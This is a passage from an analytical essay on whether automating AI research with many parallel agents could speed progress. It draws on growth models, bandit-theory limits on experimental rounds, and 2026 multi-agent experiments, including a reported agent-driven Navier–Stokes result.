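In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers may less than double the speed of progress, but enough researchers can still make progress as fast as you like. Trammell therefore adds a separate input, *parallelization technology*, which is whatever allows researchers to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them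 all at once. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but automation could reverse this.

What happens after automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

1. If it keeps pace with the growth in research inputs, the standard models' predictions still hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later.
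3. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an explosion by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. In Trammell's model, this comparison can still rule out an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown, but it can no longer show that one will happen.

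No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to try, far too many to store, let alone test. Trammell also gives two practical obstacles. The first is serial depth, meaning that a training run consists of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

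Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. However, copies also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

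Trammell does not predict that these limits will delay an intelligence explosion. Progress could also accelerate if AI researchers became more intelligent or more varied in how they think. Trammell claims that the limits matter to the outcome and that hardly anyone has measured them.

### How much faster is a larger workforce?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard growth model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to total research input raised to the power λ. They set λ to 0.6, so doubling both the researchers and the computing power for experiments makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers account for half of the input in their model, so with computing power fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3.

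Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8. The faster thinking helps more, by a factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5, because one quick thinker doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, these make progress 15 times as fast. After comparing this with other estimates, they settle on a median of 8.

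They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, the exponent on researchers. Their range runs from 0.15 to 0.6, so 30 times as many researchers could make progress 1.7 to 7.7 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the exponent might also fall as the workforce grows, because researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first.

An experiment at Meta gives some evidence. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, entered AI agents in 30 past machine-learning competitions, using between one and eight workers. Each worker had its own graphics chip (GPU), and all of them could build on solutions in a shared database. The score was the agents' average percentile among the competition's entrants. They fitted a formula in which the score rises with

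log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1),

where t is the time in hours and N the number of workers.

According to this formula, eight workers reach a score of about 74 in 24 hours. The table shows how many workers it would take to reach the same score sooner, and how many if λ were 0.6. Since every worker has its own chip, researchers and computing power grow together, so the full exponent of 0.6 applies.

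| Time to reach the score | Workers needed, fitted formula | Workers needed, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 | 8 |
| 3 hours | 230 | 256 |
| 1 hour | 30,000 | 1,600 |
| 6 minutes | about 10^28 | 74,000 |

The two formulas nearly agree at three hours but differ enormously at shorter times. Neither has a strict limit, but the fitted formula would require an impossibly large workforce to do the job in six minutes. The measurements stop at eight workers, so everything below the first row is extrapolation, and the data can't show which formula is closer for a workforce of thousands. Even the fitted formula may overstate how much extra workers help, since after 24 hours four workers scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

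### Can better experiments replace more experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company with unlimited AI researchers but a fixed supply of chips. It applies economists' standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. If chips and researchers were as hard to substitute for each other as machines and workers in American manufacturing, progress could become at most about six times as fast. If substitution were somewhat easier, the limit would be about 32 times.

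The note argues that AI research is more flexible than a factory. Good researchers can design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought adds that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. This is its answer to sceptics who may object that only such experiments count and that their number stays fixed. Even so, the note gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

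*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models another way to run fewer experiments, in which scientists use AI predictions to decide which of a vast number of possible combinations to test first.

All of this concerns the number of trials and the compute they use, while the limit on rounds applies even if trials use no compute. But smaller experiments and early stopping also shorten each round, and good predictions can make some rounds unnecessary.

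### What the theorems add

Neither Trammell nor Davidson and Houlden use bandit theory's limits on rounds. Applying those limits to AI research is an inference, and it gives very different answers for a fixed list and a chain.

Suppose researchers have a list of possible changes to a training method and want to lose at most twice as much as they would by adapting after every trial. For a plain list, they would need an estimated four rounds for a million trials and six for 10^24. A workforce that could run 10^18 times as many experiments would therefore need only two more rounds. With six rounds, the five waits before the final choice would take 25 minutes if each training run took five minutes, or 15 months if each took three months.

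So when the list of ideas is fixed, the theorems support fast progress. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments at a time may need hundreds of cycles to work through its ideas, but with enough parallel capacity it could do nearly as well in four or five. Economists studying R&D have found something similar. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that trying several approaches at once makes most sense when it is very uncertain which is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer, in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that combining parallel and successive trials raises profits, but that going beyond two successive periods adds little.

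A chain of discoveries is much harder to speed up if nobody can study a later step before solving the earlier ones. The reinforcement-learning example with 100 steps takes about 17 rounds with a million trials in each, and about 8 with a trillion. If each round took three months, this millionfold increase in trials would cut the total from about four years to two. Making each round twice as fast would save about as much time.

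The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, offers some clues about which of these AI research resembles. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the contest's records by where the idea came from. Some contestants imported an existing technique, such as the Flash Attention 3 library in record 29. A researcher with enough chips could test many such techniques in a single round. Other ideas, including the Muon optimizer in record 3, originated in the contest, so they weren't on any list of techniques to test when it began. Others were substantial adaptations of earlier work, like the U-net connections in record 11.

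Each record in the contest didn't necessarily depend on those before it. If an improvement still works when researchers remove the earlier ones, they could have found it at the same time as those. If it works only in combination with them, the improvements form a chain, and the length of that chain sets the number of cycles.

### Where research differs from a bandit

The most important difference is that researchers invent new options. A bandit learner has the whole list from the start, while a surprising result in research may suggest an experiment nobody would have thought of otherwise. This adds rounds, and no theorem gives the number. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a version of their system in which eight workers produced every solution without seeing earlier ones. It improved quickly for a few hours and then levelled off. After 72 hours it scored 65.2, close to the 63.5 of a single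 worker that built on previous solutions, while eight workers that built on one another's solutions scored 76.0.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of rounds. A learner who knows the size of the gap needs only two, and even rough knowledge helps. An AI system that has read the whole research literature may be able to dismiss most ideas without a trial and predict roughly how much the rest will help. But if those predictions are wrong, the first round will be too small or too large, and the system will need the extra rounds.

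AI researchers also test ideas on small models before using them on large ones. Suppose a small training run takes a day and a full-size run takes 90 days. Three rounds of small runs and one full-size run take 93 days, compared with 360 days if all four rounds are full-size. But if an idea helps small models and harms large ones, the laboratory finds out only at the end, and every further full-size attempt takes another 90 days. The time saved therefore depends on how reliably small runs predict the results of large ones.

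A simulation can shorten cycles in the same way, as it would in Trammell's factory. Physical work can also run in parallel without a simulation. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents tested different ideas on several robots at once and copied successful training recipes from one another. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked well, although each trial on a robot took as long as before.

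Regret may be the wrong measure, because a laboratory cares mainly about the final system. Training a thousand poor small models uses up computing time but harms nobody. When only the final choice matters, one round is enough to choose from a fixed list, so the floor of log log T rounds disappears. But extra rounds save trials and chips are expensive, so a laboratory may still choose several rounds, or need them if it is short of chips. In a chain of discoveries, the floor remains even if only the final result matters.

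Faster thinking shortens only part of a research cycle. Suppose researchers spend one day designing an experiment and analysing its results, and the experiment runs for two days. If they think 30 times as fast, the cycle falls from three days to just over two, so progress is about 1.5 times as fast. To get the factor of 5.5 in Davidson and Houlden's model from shorter cycles alone, thinking would have to take up about 85% of the original cycle. If it takes up less, the researchers can reach that factor only by using their extra thought to get by with fewer or shorter experiments.

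Davidson and Houlden address part of this problem in a variant of their model. Each time software progress doubles in speed, training runs must take half as long, so some of the software improvement goes into shortening training instead of making systems more capable. The estimated chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changes, staying at about 57%. However, the variant assumes that better software can keep shortening training runs, which is one of the points in dispute.

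### What happens when more agents work on the same problem

Trammell suggests measuring the limits of parallel work by giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and comparing how far each population gets in a fixed time. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how better coordination changes that size. Because every population has the same starting point and time limit, the test would separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

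Several experiments in 2026 come close to this. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. When agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 100 attempts and only 4.3 for 10,000.

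Agents did better in small teams that shared notes. With 100 agents, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than agents working alone. One team of 100 scored lower than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, and lower than one team of 64 on the same tasks. On one task, doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so these agents seem to have run out of good ideas before the session ended.

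Larger groups can still help when the work divides easily. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51% and 1,024 reached 55%. The pass rate was first above 30% at the 90-minute checkpoint with 8 agents and at the 30-minute checkpoint with 128. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, whereas λ = 0.6 would make them 5.3 times as fast. This comparison is very rough because the checkpoints were far apart.

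Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one agent with four separate agents at the same total cost. The four did better on three of the four tasks. On the other task, improving a five-minute training run for a small language model, they did no better than the single agent. But each of the four had a quarter of the budget, so if each spent it at the same rate as the single agent, they reached the same result in about a quarter of the time.

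The best results came from four agents that saw one another's solutions and restarted three times from the best one so far, with no memory of earlier attempts. On a programming contest, the first restart raised the average score by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%. The gains shrank for a different reason than the gains from extra rounds in a bandit do. Agents with a long history made smaller and smaller changes to their solutions. When Tan and colleagues let a team continue from the same point with its memory intact, it gained only 1.4%, compared with 9.2% after a restart. The plateau was therefore largely due to a weakness that better agents might not have.

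Coordination can reduce duplicated work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that explored independently with agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles. In all seven comparisons, the coordinated agents wrote faster programs for graphics chips, cutting running time by 1.9% to 27.5%.

METR (2026) has begun to measure how well agents do on the NanoGPT speedrun itself. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposes to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. That would show how much progress a given sum buys, but not how quickly a larger population could make that progress.

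These studies vary the number of agents, their budget or how they share results. To measure directly how many rounds are needed, an experimenter would have to keep the agents and the number of trials fixed and vary only how often the agents see results. The problem would resemble a fixed list if four exchanges did nearly as well as forty, and a chain if performance kept improving with every exchange.

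### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and that the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work.

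The agents still worked in stages. A group of nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After they solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Different groups then tried different approaches, and OpenAI later collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The Euler solution can't have come before hour 50, so the agents solved Navier–Stokes at most about 38 hours later.

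OpenAI doesn't report how many times the groups exchanged insights, or how a smaller population would have done. The result shows that 10,000 agents can solve a hard problem in days, but not that doing so requires that many.

Searching for a proof also differs from most experiments. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out, mathematicians can check ideas by computation alone, while biologists have to use a laboratory. An agent can test one step of a proof by reasoning about it or running a program, then go straight to the next. The results aren't noisy, so one correct check settles whether a step is valid. A long chain of reasoning can therefore fit into a few days. After the agents had found the answer, writing the whole Navier–Stokes proof in the Lean language and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

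In the protein experiments that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo Bioworks, each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours. Even with no time for preparation or analysis, a laboratory could fit only four rounds of reactions into 88 hours. More robots would allow more reactions in each round but not a fifth round.

AI research lies between these two cases. Its experiments run on computers, so agents can start them without waiting for patients or chemicals, but the steps of a training run must happen in sequence. With the five-minute runs that Tan and colleagues used, agents could complete about 1,000 rounds in 88 hours. On the heavier competition tasks in Meta's experiment, a single agent that waits for each result can test between 1 and 20 solutions a day, or between 3 and 73 rounds in the same time. If every trial were a three-month training run, the first round would not finish within 88 hours, however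 many agents were used.
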